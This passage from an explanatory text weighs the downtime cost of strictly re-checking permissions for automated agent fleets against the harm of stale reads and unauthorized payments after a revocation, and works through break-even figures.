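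The workers should also send only the passages that need translating. Alternatively, the company could keep the texts in-house by running a translation model on its own machines, if the translations are good enough. Zhou and Zhang recommend comparing different plans for the same task before granting permissions, and give the example of processing records locally instead of sending them to a hosted service.

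### When the stricter rule costs more

Suppose the client has already published the old drawings to every bidder. The company could still check the newest permissions before each read and refuse all reads when it can't get them. If this stops the fleet for two working hours a year, and each hour costs $500 because staff are waiting, the stricter rule costs $1,000 a year, not counting the slower checks.

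Assume also that two revocations a year catch the contractor's agents in the middle of a job, that the stricter rule prevents about 1,000 reads each time, and that each read does one cent of harm. The harm it prevents is

2 × 1,000 × $0.01 = $20 a year.

The company would spend fifty times as much as it saved. Even if a revocation happened during an outage and the agents copied all 10,000 drawings in the folder, the harm would be only $100.

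The two sides are equal when each read does 50 cents of harm. Reading a confidential drawing could easily do more harm than that, and an unauthorized payment does far more. With ordinary checks, twenty workers that each pay one $1,000 invoice a second could make 100 payments in the five seconds after a revocation, while the stricter payment rule allows only one. At two revocations a year, the stricter rule prevents up to $198,000 in unauthorized payments annually.

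The company can estimate the cost of an outage fairly well from its own records, but the harm of one stale read is mostly a guess. It is therefore easier to calculate the break-even value first and then judge whether the real harm is clearly above or below it.
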